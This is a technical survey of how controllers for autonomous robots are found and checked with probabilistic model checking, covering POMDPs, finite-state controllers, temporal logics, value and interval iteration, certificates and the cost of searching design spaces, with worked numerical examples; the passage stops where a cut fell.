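# Finding and verifying controllers for autonomous systems with probabilistic guarantees

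## Controllers, probabilistic models and temporal specifications

A controller is a rule that picks an autonomous system's next action from what the system has observed. Warehouse robots and delivery drones both use controllers in a partly random world, where wheels slip and people step in the way, so even a good controller will fail on some runs. An engineer can often still guarantee a minimum probability of success, for example that a robot using a given controller has at least a 0.95 probability of reaching its goal without crashing.

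An engineer can calculate such a number by writing down a probabilistic model of the robot and its surroundings, stating the requirement as a formula, and running a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely the model is to meet the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of these programs, explains that the output can be either a yes or no to whether the probability lies above a threshold, or the probability itself, up to some precision. The same computation can help find a controller if nobody has designed one yet. The engineer fixes a finite set of candidates, has the software compute the probability for each, and accepts one that reaches the threshold.

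### Models

The simplest model is a Markov chain. It has a finite set S of states, an initial state s0, and for every state s a probability p(s′ | s) of moving next to each state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state, and there are no actions to choose. A run is an infinite sequence of states. The probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

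In each state of a Markov decision process (MDP), something outside the model picks an action a, which fixes the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. When the robot chooses to go east from one cell, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

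The controller of an MDP sees the state, but real robots often do not know exactly where they are. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) accounts for this with a finite set Z of observations and a function O that assigns an observation to every state. In state s, the controller receives only O(s), and different states can have the same observation. Such states must have the same available actions, since otherwise the controller could use the available actions to tell them apart.

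For example, a robot starts in state s0, which it observes as "open", and can take action c or d. Both actions tend to bring it to state s1 or s2, and it observes either one as "narrow". From there it can go left or right, and it ends up at the goal or in a crash, both of which are final.

| State | Observation | Action | Next state, with probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | open | c | s1 (0.6), s2 (0.2), s0 again (0.2) |
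| s0 | open | d | s1 (0.5), s2 (0.4), crash (0.1) |
| s1 | narrow | left | goal (0.9), crash (0.1) |
| s1 | narrow | right | goal (0.5), crash (0.5) |
| s2 | narrow | left | goal (0.2), crash (0.8) |
| s2 | narrow | right | goal (0.95), crash (0.05) |

A robot that could tell s1 from s2 would go left in s1 and right in s2. This one cannot.

### Controllers

A controller, also called a policy, strategy or scheduler, maps every history of observations and actions to a next action. A memoryless controller uses only the current observation. For the robot above, a memoryless controller specifies one action for when the view is open and one for when it is narrow, so there are four candidates: c with left, c with right, d with left, and d with right.

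Finite-state controllers are a middle ground between controllers with no memory and those with unlimited memory. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) defines one as a tuple σ = (N, n0, γ, δ), where N is a finite set of memory nodes and n0 is the starting node. When the controller is in node n and observes z, it takes the action γ(n, z) and moves to the node δ(n, z). A memoryless controller is the special case with one node.

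The nodes can keep track of simple information, such as the number of steps taken. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a grid that sees only the colour of its cell, and whose moves each succeed with probability 0.9. A controller with four nodes sends it right three times and then up and down between two safe cells. All three moves to the right succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and if they do, the robot stays safe forever. Memory can greatly improve a controller's chance of success. In a partially observable version of their grid, Kwiatkowska and colleagues make two cells look the same. Every controller that always takes the same action in both cells then has probability zero of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard, but a controller that goes east twice and then south has a real chance of doing so.

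These controllers are deterministic, meaning they never choose actions at random. Determinism keeps the number of candidate controllers finite once the number of nodes is fixed, and it makes failures easier to reproduce. However, a deterministic controller with little memory can trap a robot in a loop that an occasional random move could break.

Once a controller is running in a model, no choices remain, and the result is a Markov chain, the induced chain. Its states are pairs (s, n) of a model state and a memory node. From (s, n) the chain moves to (s′, n′) with probability

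p(s′ | s, γ(n, O(s))) if n′ = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise.

For the candidate "c with left", the induced chain keeps only the c row and the two left rows of the table. One run stays in s0 once, moves to s1 and reaches the goal, with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108. Many other runs reach the goal, and a model checker has to account for all of them.

### Specifications

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about a whole run, such as "reach the goal without crashing". Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) combine labels that are true or false in each state, such as goal and crash, using "and", "or", "not" (¬) and operators that refer to later points of the run.

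| Formula | A run satisfies it if |
| --- | --- |
| X goal ("next") | the next state is the goal |
| F goal ("eventually") | the run reaches the goal at some point |
| F≤k goal | the run reaches the goal within k steps |
| G ¬crash ("always") | the run never crashes |
| ¬crash U goal ("until") | the run reaches the goal and does not crash before that |

Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G. Both are defined using the until operator, U. F goal abbreviates "true U goal", and G ¬crash means that F crash is false.

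These formulas can hold on different runs. A robot that never leaves its parking place satisfies G ¬crash on every run and F goal on none. In the example with s0, s1 and s2, a crash is final, so F goal and ¬crash U goal hold on exactly the same runs. If the robot could drive on after a collision, a run that reached the goal after a crash would satisfy F goal but not ¬crash U goal. A step limit also changes which runs satisfy a formula. Action c can leave the robot in s0 long enough that it reaches the goal only after more than two steps, so some runs satisfy F goal but not F≤2 goal.

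Operators can also be nested. G(request → F response) means that a response eventually follows every request, and F(a and F b) means that the robot eventually visits place a and, at the same moment or later, place b.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. A chain has many runs, so a specification for a chain adds a bound on probability. P≥λ(φ) holds if the runs that satisfy φ have total probability at least λ. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a controller that reaches the goal with probability 0.82, which satisfies P≥0.8(F goal) but violates P≥0.9(F goal).

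This P operator comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula is true or false of a state, and P operators can be nested. For instance, P≥0.9(F P≥0.99(G ¬crash)) says that with probability at least 0.9 the robot reaches a state from which, with probability at least 0.99, it will never crash. PCTL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each P, so it can't place a single bound on "visit a and visit b" (F a ∧ F b). Two separate bounds are not equivalent, because a robot that visits a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.9 might visit both with a probability of only 0.8. Model checkers such as PRISM therefore accept full LTL formulas inside P, although checking them takes more computation.

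### The question

Given a model M, a specification φ, a finite design space D of candidate controllers and a threshold λ between 0 and 1, the central problem is to decide whether some controller σ in D induces a chain in M that satisfies P≥λ(φ).

A few parameters usually describe the design space, each with a short list of possible values, and a candidate assigns one value to each parameter. The robot has a parameter for "open", with the values c and d, and a parameter for "narrow", with the values left and right. With more memory, each pair of node and observation has a parameter, whose value is an action together with the next node. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) calls the task of finding a satisfying choice of values feasibility. If there is none, the search should report that, as *Counterexample-Driven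 Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* (2019) makes explicit. A search method is sound if every candidate it accepts meets the threshold in the model, and complete if it finds a candidate whenever one exists in the design space. *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) also considers the more demanding tasks of sorting all candidates into those that satisfy the specification and those that violate it, and of finding the candidate with the highest probability.

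When an MDP's controller sees the full state, there is little need to restrict the search to a finite set, because efficient algorithms find the best controller directly. Under partial observation the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. Chakraborty and colleagues show that unlimited memory is unnecessary in one important case. If any controller avoids the bad states forever with probability above some threshold, then a finite-state controller does so too. But no algorithm can work out in advance how many nodes will be enough, because checking every controller up to that size would then decide the problem. Fixing the number of nodes makes the problem decidable, though it is still NP-complete, as *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes, so no known method is fast on every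 instance. The restriction also limits what a negative answer means, since a controller with one more node might reach λ even if no candidate in the set does.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verifying an MDP, which means showing that the bound holds under every possible controller, from synthesis, which means finding one controller under which it holds. Checking every controller makes sense when the open choices belong to an adversary or to a scheduler that the designer does not control. If the designer has already settled on a single controller, only the chain it induces needs to be checked. Usage varies, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also applies the name "probabilistic model checking" to the search for a satisfying controller.

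A tester runs the robot or a simulator many times and counts successes, which gives an estimate with a statistical error. A model checker instead covers all runs of the model, including the infinitely long ones that no test can finish. I don't think model checking replaces testing, because only a trial with the physical machine can reveal that the model is wrong.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximise expected reward, which is not always the same as meeting a probability threshold. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, with no discount for delay, its expected reward is its probability of reaching the goal. The best controller then meets any threshold λ that some controller can meet. In practice, rewards mix several concerns, such as a penalty for crashing and a small penalty for each step. A controller can then score highly by trading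 safety for speed, and the score alone does not reveal the probability of a crash. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out how hard it is to write a reward for a task like patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, and warns that the reward may not match the true objective. Even a well-chosen reward expresses a different goal from a threshold. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that someone who only wants an outcome to have at least a certain probability is indifferent to any increase above it, whereas rewarding the outcome pushes the learner to make it as likely as possible.

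### History

Model checking dates from 1981, and probabilistic versions followed within a few years. Katoen's *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape* reports that early researchers examined whether a program satisfies a property with probability one. They mainly studied randomised algorithms, whose correctness is hard to judge by intuition. Hart and Sharir worked on this problem in 1984. Vardi (1985) and Pnueli and Zuck (1986) extended it to concurrent programs under a worst-case scheduler. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) showed how to compute the exact probability that a Markov chain satisfies an LTL formula, in time polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. Hansson and Jonsson introduced PCTL in the same period, and others soon extended it to MDPs. PRISM appeared in the early 2000s and Storm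 in the following decade.

Researchers later moved from checking designs to producing them. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, see this shift most clearly in robotics. They describe mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software reruns a model checker as the map changes, and underwater vehicles whose computed controllers outperformed hand-designed ones in a real trial. Most of this work relies on MDPs, where the controller observes the whole state. Methods that search finite design spaces developed in parallel, for systems that standard MDP synthesis does not fit, such as a robot with poor sensors or a team whose members each see only part of their surroundings.

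## Checking one candidate controller

To check a candidate controller, a probabilistic model checker builds the chain that the controller induces, computes the probability that a run of this chain satisfies the specification, and compares that probability with λ. For the small robot with actions c and d, this can be done by hand. Realistic chains can have millions of states, and at that size model checkers have sometimes returned badly wrong probabilities. Much recent work therefore studies how far engineers can trust the computed probabilities.

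### Building the chain

The model checker builds only the reachable part of the chain, starting from the initial pair (s0, n0) of model state and memory node. For each pair, it looks up the controller's action and adds every pair that can come next, until no new pairs appear.

If the specification is F goal, this chain contains everything the calculation needs. Other formulas depend on what happened earlier in the run, which the pair (s, n) may not record. For these, the model checker translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads the labels of each visited state and tracks progress. For "visit a and visit b" (F a ∧ F b), the automaton has four states: neither place visited, only a, only b, and both. The model checker then builds a larger chain, the product, whose states are triples (s, n, q), where q is the automaton's current state. A run satisfies the formula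 exactly if it reaches a triple in which q is "both". Checking an LTL formula therefore becomes a question about reaching certain states, as Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues explain in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026).

No finite part of a run determines whether the run satisfies a formula such as G(request → F response), so the model checker needs an extra step. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a bottom component, a set of states that it can never leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Runs that enter a given bottom component of the product therefore either satisfy the formula with probability 1 or violate it with probability 1. The model checker identifies the components where runs satisfy the formula and computes the probability of reaching one of them.

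The product has at most |S| · |N| · |Q| states, where Q is the set of automaton states. Doubling the number of memory nodes at most doubles the size of the chain, but the automaton can grow much faster as the task gets more complex. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a robot that has to inspect three sensors in any order while avoiding a hazard. Its automaton must track which sensors the robot has inspected, which takes 2³ = 8 states, plus one for a violation. With a model of 100,000 states and a controller with four nodes, the product for this task has up to 3.6 million states. Ten sensors would require an automaton with 1,025 states. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

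### Solving for the probability

Let x(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s of the finished chain. At the goal it is 1. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

x(s) = Σ p(s′ | s) · x(s′), summed over all s′.

Before solving these equations, the model checker finds the states where the probability of reaching the goal is 0 or 1. A backward search from the goal finds every state that has some path to it, and all other states have probability 0. A state has probability 1 if no path leads from it to a probability-0 state without passing through the goal first. Both steps use only the graph of possible transitions, so they involve no arithmetic.

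Finding the zeros also ensures that the equations have exactly one solution. A state where the robot stays parked forever has the equation x = x, which any number satisfies, so the model checker sets x to 0 there before solving the remaining equations.

For the candidate "c with left", the crash state has probability 0, so x(s1) = 0.9 and x(s2) = 0.2. The equation for the initial state is

x(s0) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 · x(s0) = 0.58 + 0.2 · x(s0),

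and therefore x(s0) = 0.58 / 0.8 = 0.725. The other three candidates work the same way.

| Candidate | Equation for x = x(s0) | Probability of reaching the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c with left | x = 0.58 + 0.2x | 0.725 |
| c with right | x = 0.49 + 0.2x | 0.6125 |
| d with left | x = 0.53 | 0.53 |
| d with right | x = 0.63 | 0.63 |

Only "c with left" passes with λ = 0.7, and none pass with λ = 0.75. In the narrow passage, left is better after starting with c, and right is better after starting with d, because d leads to s2 more often. An engineer who tuned the two parameters separately could therefore end up with the wrong pair.

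This calculation solved s1 and s2 before s0, and model checkers often work in the same order on larger chains. They split the chain into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another, and solve each group after the other groups it can reach. If the chain has no cycles except self-loops, one pass is enough, and the time grows linearly with the number of transitions. Inside a large component, the equations depend on each other. Gaussian elimination can take time cubic in the number of states, so most tools approximate the solution instead.

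### Value iteration and its stopping rule

The usual approximation is value iteration. It starts with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Each round then replaces every state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. After k rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so the values rise towards the true probabilities and never exceed them.

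With the values for s1 and s2 already set to 0.9 and 0.2, the successive values for s0 under "c with left" are 0, 0.58, 0.696, 0.7192, 0.72384 and so on. The traditional rule is to stop when the values barely change. With a cutoff of 0.03, the program stops at 0.7192, because the last change was 0.0232. If λ = 0.72, it then rejects the controller even though its true probability is 0.725.

A smaller cutoff would fix this case, but no cutoff is safe for every model, because a small change can also mean slow progress. Haddad and Monmege designed a Markov chain that shows an extreme case of this problem. In robot terms, the robot leaves its starting point along one of two corridors with equal probability. One corridor ends at the goal and the other in a crash, each 20 steps from the start. At every step inside a corridor, the robot advances with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start.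 By symmetry, it reaches the goal with probability 1/2. But in value iteration, the goal's value spreads back one state per round and halves each time. The value at the start first rises above zero in round 20, to (1/2)²⁰, which is less than one in a million. With a cutoff of one in a million, the program stops in that round and reports a probability of almost zero.

Hartmanns and colleagues ran two model checkers, Storm and mcsta, on a version of this model with an extra choice of action. The lowest and highest achievable probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, but ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500 in both tools. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade ago.

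Whether the error is dangerous depends on the specification. If a program underestimates the probability of reaching the goal, it can reject a good controller, but apart from rounding errors it will not accept a bad one. For "never crash", the program computes the probability of a crash and subtracts it from 1, so underestimating that probability overestimates safety and can lead the program to accept a bad controller. For "c with left", the computed crash probabilities are 0.22, 0.264 and 0.2728, and the same cutoff stops the program at the third value. It reports a safety probability of 0.7272 and accepts the controller at λ = 0.726, although the true value is 0.725.

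### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration solves the stopping problem by running value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true probability always lies between the two values.

| Round | From below | From above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.696 | 0.736 |
| 3 | 0.7192 | 0.7272 |
| 4 | 0.72384 | 0.72544 |

With λ = 0.72, the program cannot decide after the third round because 0.72 lies between the two bounds. In the fourth round, the lower bound rises above 0.72, so the program can accept the controller. It can reject a controller when the upper bound is below λ. With λ = 0.73, for example, it can reject this one after the third round.

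The upper values only come down to the true values if the equations have a single solution. The parked robot's upper value would stay at 1 forever if the program had not already set it to 0. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that the gap closes after this preparation. If η is the smallest transition probability and every state has some path to a final state within I steps, the gap is at most (1 − η^I)^i after i · I rounds. For "c with left", η = 0.1 and I = 2, so this formula guarantees a gap of one in a million only after 2,750 rounds. Nine rounds are actually enough once s1 and s2 have their values, because each round shrinks the gap by a factor of five. The program can stop before the guaranteed number of rounds because it can check the actual gap.

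*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) avoids most of the iteration from above. It runs ordinary value iteration until the values settle, guesses a slightly higher upper bound, and tests the guess with one more round. If no state's value goes up, the guess is an upper bound. Suppose iteration stops at 0.7192 and the guess is 0.7492. The next round gives 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.7492 = 0.72984, which is lower, so 0.7492 is an upper bound. A lower guess of 0.7242 fails because the next round gives 0.72484, which is higher. After a failed guess, the method continues iterating from below and then tries again. On difficult models it may need many attempts and be slower than interval iteration.

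None of these methods can decide the case where the true value exactly equals λ. If both are 0.725, the two bounds keep converging on 0.725, but λ always stays between them. Exact arithmetic can decide this case because it works with fractions and returns 29/40, but the fractions can become enormous in large models.

Rounding is another source of error. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which can represent 0.58 only approximately, and the errors can add up over millions of operations. Safe rounding rounds every operation down when computing the lower bound and up when computing the upper bound. Both bounds then remain correct, though rounding may keep them from ever meeting. Hartmanns and colleagues found that, on the corridor model with the added choice, every implementation without exact arithmetic fails once the corridors are long enough.

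### How the methods compare

The same researchers tested the main algorithms on 80 benchmark instances, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory for each. Most of the benchmarks are MDPs, where the program also has to find the best or worst actions. An induced chain is an MDP with one action per state, so the same programs handle it, usually with less work. For the 71 instances with a known reference result, the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%.

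| Method and tool | Instances solved | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 |
| Ordinary value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration, Storm | 77 | 0 |
| Interval iteration, Storm | 77 | 0 |
| Linear programming with the Gurobi solver, Storm | 47 | 1 |
| Policy iteration with exact arithmetic, Storm | 50 | 0 |
| Value iteration with exact rational search, Storm | 25 | 0 |

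Ordinary value iteration was the fastest, but in Storm the sound variants solved more instances correctly within the time limit. There seems to be little reason to use the old stopping rule when the guarantee matters. Linear programming has the best theoretical complexity, polynomial time, but it almost always did worse in practice.

Policy iteration is the closest of these to checking candidates one by one, because it repeatedly fixes a controller, solves the induced chain, and looks for improvements. Its accuracy depended heavily on the equation solver. Several fast approximate solvers led to between 3 and 10 wrong results, while optimistic value iteration and LU decomposition, a direct method, led to none. LU decomposition even solved more instances with exact fractions than with floating-point numbers, perhaps because rounding errors make policy iteration change controllers needlessly.

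Which method is best also depends on the model. Hartmanns and colleagues also tested 200 models from runtime monitoring, where a program estimates the current risk of a running system. These models contain many transitions back to the initial state, much like the corridors, and value iteration gave wrong results on many of the models. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* that such transitions come from the standard method for computing a probability given some evidence, which sends every run that can no longer match the evidence back to the start. Their own method avoids these cycles by comparing two probabilities directly. If the original model has no cycles, it decides in linear time whether the conditional probability reaches a threshold.

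A program that implements a sound algorithm can still give wrong results. In mcsta, optimistic, sound and interval iteration gave 2, 13 and 12 wrong results respectively, and Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that bugs in a preprocessing step caused at least some of them. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode of *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), another method with two-sided bounds, contains an omission that shows up on only one of 78 models in a standard benchmark set. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a mistake.

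### Certificates

An engineer can avoid trusting a large model checker by having it output a certificate, a short proof of its result that a much simpler program can check. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed certificates that work for every finite MDP. For a single chain, a certificate that the probability is at least λ has two parts:

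- a value x(s) for each state, such that one round of value iteration does not lower any value
- a rank r(s) for each state, such that every state other than the goal with a positive value has a finite rank, and every such state has a possible next state of lower rank

For "c with left" and λ = 0.72, the certificate can give s0 the value 0.72, s1 the value 0.9 and s2 the value 0.2, with 1 for the goal and 0 for the crash. The checker computes 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.724 for s0, which is at least 0.72, and finds that the other values stay the same. The ranks are 0 for the goal, 1 for s1 and s2, and 2 for s0. The checker has therefore proved, without solving any equations, that the controller reaches the goal with probability at least 0.72.

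The ranks rule out false claims about loops. For example, a certificate could assign the parked robot the value 1, which a round of value iteration would leave unchanged. The certificate would fail because the robot's only next state is its current one, which cannot have a lower rank than itself. Upper bounds don't need ranks. If a round of value iteration increases none of the values, they are upper bounds, which is also why the test in optimistic value iteration works.

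A certificate has to satisfy its inequalities exactly, so a tiny rounding error can invalidate it. When Chatterjee and colleagues ran interval iteration with normal rounding, many of the resulting certificates were invalid. Safe rounding helped, and so did smoothing, which moves each value only part of the way towards its new value at each iteration. They solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances by combining one of these modified versions of interval iteration with exact policy iteration.

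With exact policy iteration, producing certificates took up to about twice as long as normal model checking, and with interval iteration it typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Producing them usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time above ten million states. The researchers wrote a checker and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The checker usually finishes within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states. Checking certificates exposed bugs in the researchers' additions to Storm.

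These certificates cover reachability and expected rewards. For a general LTL formula, an engineer can certify the probability in the product chain, but has to trust the program that built the automaton and the product. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses ω-regular properties, which include all LTL formulas.

### Verified model checkers

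Instead of checking each result, researchers can prove the model checker correct. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration, from the mathematical definition down to low-level code with safe rounding. They built the code into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark instances with one million to 100 million states. It was about as fast as the unverified versions, and every run reached the required precision within ten minutes. The proof guarantees that the two floating-point bounds are correct, but not that they will come close together, which the researchers could confirm only by experiment.

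A verified program needs no separate check after each run, which helps when a search evaluates thousands of candidates. With certificates, developers can keep improving the fast, unverified program without redoing any proofs. Neither approach yet verifies every step from the engineer's model file to the final number. In mcsta, the code that reads the model and simplifies it before interval iteration is still unverified, and Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the construction of the MDP from its description.

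A search that stops at the first satisfactory controller needs only one certificate, for the controller it accepts. If it wrongly rejects other candidates, it may miss a good controller, but the guarantee for the accepted one still holds. Certifying that no candidate reaches λ is much more work because it requires an upper bound for every candidate, or for groups of candidates that together cover the design space.

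## How many candidates there are and what checking them all costs

The simplest search method is to check every candidate. It is sound and complete, and for the small robot it takes only four calculations. For a robot with four actions, six observations and three memory nodes, it takes about 2.7·10¹⁹ calculations. This number depends on how the engineer describes the design space, usually as a table, a program with gaps or a small decision tree.

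### Tables, sketches and trees

A finite-state controller can be written as a table with one entry for each pair of memory node and observation. The engineer has to choose only the number of nodes, k, and doesn't need to know what a good controller looks like.

In a program sketch, the engineer writes most of the controller as a program and leaves holes in it, each with a short list of options. *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives a sketch of a power manager for a device that processes requests from a queue. The program divides the queue's fill level into four bands and sets a power mode for each. The holes are two of the boundaries between bands, with 5 and 4 options; the power mode for each band, with 3 options (sleep, idle or active); and the queue's capacity, with 10 options (1 to 10). The sketch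 therefore describes 5 × 4 × 3⁴ × 10 = 16,200 programs.

A decision tree restricts the shape of the controller, usually so that people can read it. Each inner node compares a state variable with a constant, such as x ≤ 3, and each leaf gives an action. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, describe a slippery maze where the best controller takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit. A tree needs a depth of at least 4 to represent that controller, but a tree of depth 2 takes only 13.3 steps. Searching the trees directly can also be better than compressing a controller that a model checker has already computed. In some of their experiments, the optimal controller from the model checker Storm did not fit into a tree of depth 5, although a different optimal controller fitted into one of depth 2.

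A full tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 inner nodes and 2^d leaves. With t possible tests at each inner node and a set A of actions, there are t^(2^d − 1) · |A|^(2^d) trees. With four actions and ten tests, there are 256,000 trees of depth 2 and about 4.3·10²⁴ of depth 4.

### Counting finite-state controllers

A table for k nodes and a set Z of observations has k·|Z| entries. Each entry can hold any of |A| actions together with any of k next nodes, which gives |A|·k options. The number of deterministic controllers is therefore

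(|A|·k)^(k·|Z|).

An extra node adds |Z| entries to the table and gives every existing entry more options. The following table shows the number of candidates for four actions and six observations, and the time needed to check them all if each check takes a millisecond.

| Nodes | Entries | Options per entry | Candidates | Time to check all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
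| 2 | 12 | 8 | 6.9·10¹⁰ | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 2.7·10¹⁹ | 840 million years |

For a team of robots, the numbers multiply. Two robots with two nodes each have about 4.7·10²¹ joint candidates.

Many of these tables describe the same behaviour, and plain enumeration checks them all. If a two-node controller never leaves its first node, the six entries for the second node have no effect, so each of the 4,096 memoryless controllers appears at least 8⁶ = 262,144 times among the two-node tables.

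An engineer can also shrink the table by allowing extra memory only for some observations. Andriushchenko and colleagues note in their work on finite-state controllers that many problems need memory for only a few observations. If one of the six observations gets two entries and the others get one each, the table has seven entries with eight options each. That leaves about 2.1 million candidates instead of 69 billion.

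The number of candidates in a sketch grows in a similar way, as Herman's protocol shows. An odd number of identical network stations form a ring and have to agree on which of them holds a token. Each station stores one bit and can read one neighbour's bit. In every round, a station sets its bit by a coin flip if the two bits are equal, and otherwise copies its neighbour's. The designer chooses the bias of the coin. If the possible biases are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, there are nine candidates, few enough to check separately.

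Andriushchenko and colleagues then give each station one bit of memory. A station can now use a different coin for each memory value, and they count eight ways to update the memory, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 candidates. Letting the coin and the update also depend on the two visible bits multiplies the number of coin choices by four and the number of updates by four, which gives 10,368 candidates. An improved variant has over 3 million. The figures 648 and 10,368 are probably too low, because there are four combinations of old memory value and coin result, and a free choice of new value for each would allow 2⁴ = 16 updates rather than eight.

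### The total cost

The time needed to check every candidate is the number of candidates times the time for one check. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the time for one check is polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller. Going from two nodes to three makes the induced chain at most one and a half times as large, but in the example above it multiplies the number of candidates by almost 400 million. Faster model checking or more computers therefore help very little. A thousand computers could check all the two-node controllers in about 19 hours but would need 840,000 years for three nodes.

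Even small models can have a huge number of candidates. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a refuelling benchmark with 877 states and 1.1·10⁴¹ candidates. Their larger power-manager sketch describes 43 million programs, which would take over a month to check one by one.

A search for any satisfactory controller can stop at the first one it finds. If one candidate in a thousand is satisfactory, a search in random order needs about a thousand checks on average, however large the design space is. Enumeration is impractical mainly when satisfactory candidates are extremely rare, when there are none, or when the engineer wants the best one.

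### When enumeration is unnecessary

Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, recall two classical results about MDPs whose controller sees the full state and only has to reach a goal. Some deterministic memoryless controller achieves the highest possible probability, so neither memory nor randomness helps. And linear programming can compute that probability in polynomial time. It finds the smallest non-negative values x(s) such that x is 1 at the goal and

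x(s) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) for every other state s and every action a.

With 20 states and four actions, there are about 1.1 trillion memoryless controllers but at most 80 of these inequalities.

This works because switching to a better action in one state never lowers the probability of success from another. If the small robot could distinguish s1 from s2, its best actions there would not depend on what it did in s0, and with action c it would reach the goal with probability 0.73 / 0.8 = 0.9125. But it cannot distinguish them, so it has a single entry for "narrow". The better value for that entry depends on the entry for "open", so the search has to consider combinations.

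Restricting the controller's shape causes the same difficulty even with full observation. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that finding the best decision tree of a given form is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof builds an MDP in which every state has a different correct action, so a successful tree must tell all the states apart. Doing this with a tree of limited depth amounts to choosing three-element subsets from a given list so that each element of a set belongs to exactly one of them, a problem already known to be hard.

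### How hard the problem is in general

The difficulty of deciding whether some controller reaches λ depends on which controllers are allowed.

| Design space | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| All controllers of a fully observed MDP | polynomial time |
| A finite family of Markov chains, such as a sketch | NP-hard |
| Deterministic POMDP controllers with a fixed number of nodes | NP-complete |
| Randomised POMDP controllers with a fixed number of nodes | ETR-complete |
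| POMDP controllers with unlimited memory | undecidable |

For deterministic controllers of fixed size, a solution is easy to confirm with one run of the model checker. Finding one may take exponential time in the worst case, but a search that exploits the structure of a particular problem can still be fast.

Randomised controllers can use any probability between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many of them and enumeration is impossible. Suppose the small robot chooses c with probability p when the view is open, and left with probability q when it is narrow. Its probability of reaching the goal is

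(0.63 − 0.14p − 0.1q + 0.19pq) / (1 − 0.2p).

The four deterministic candidates are the cases where p and q are each 0 or 1. To decide whether some randomised controller reaches λ, an algorithm has to solve a polynomial inequality, and a larger table gives the inequality more variables and higher powers. ETR, the existential theory of the reals, is the class of such problems. According to Junges and colleagues, ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a root. An engineer can avoid this by allowing only a short list of probabilities, like the nine coins in Herman's protocol, which makes the design space finite again.

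When a controller can use unlimited memory, no algorithm can even approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal for every POMDP. Madani, Hanks and Condon published this result in 2003, and Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. Even if the engineer knows that the highest probability is either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can always determine which.

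An engineer can still search through controllers with one node, then two, then three. If any controller reaches the goal with probability above λ, this search eventually finds one, because such a controller exceeds λ within some finite number of steps, and a finite-state controller can store the full history of those steps. But if no controller exceeds λ, the search never ends.

Some special cases are easier:

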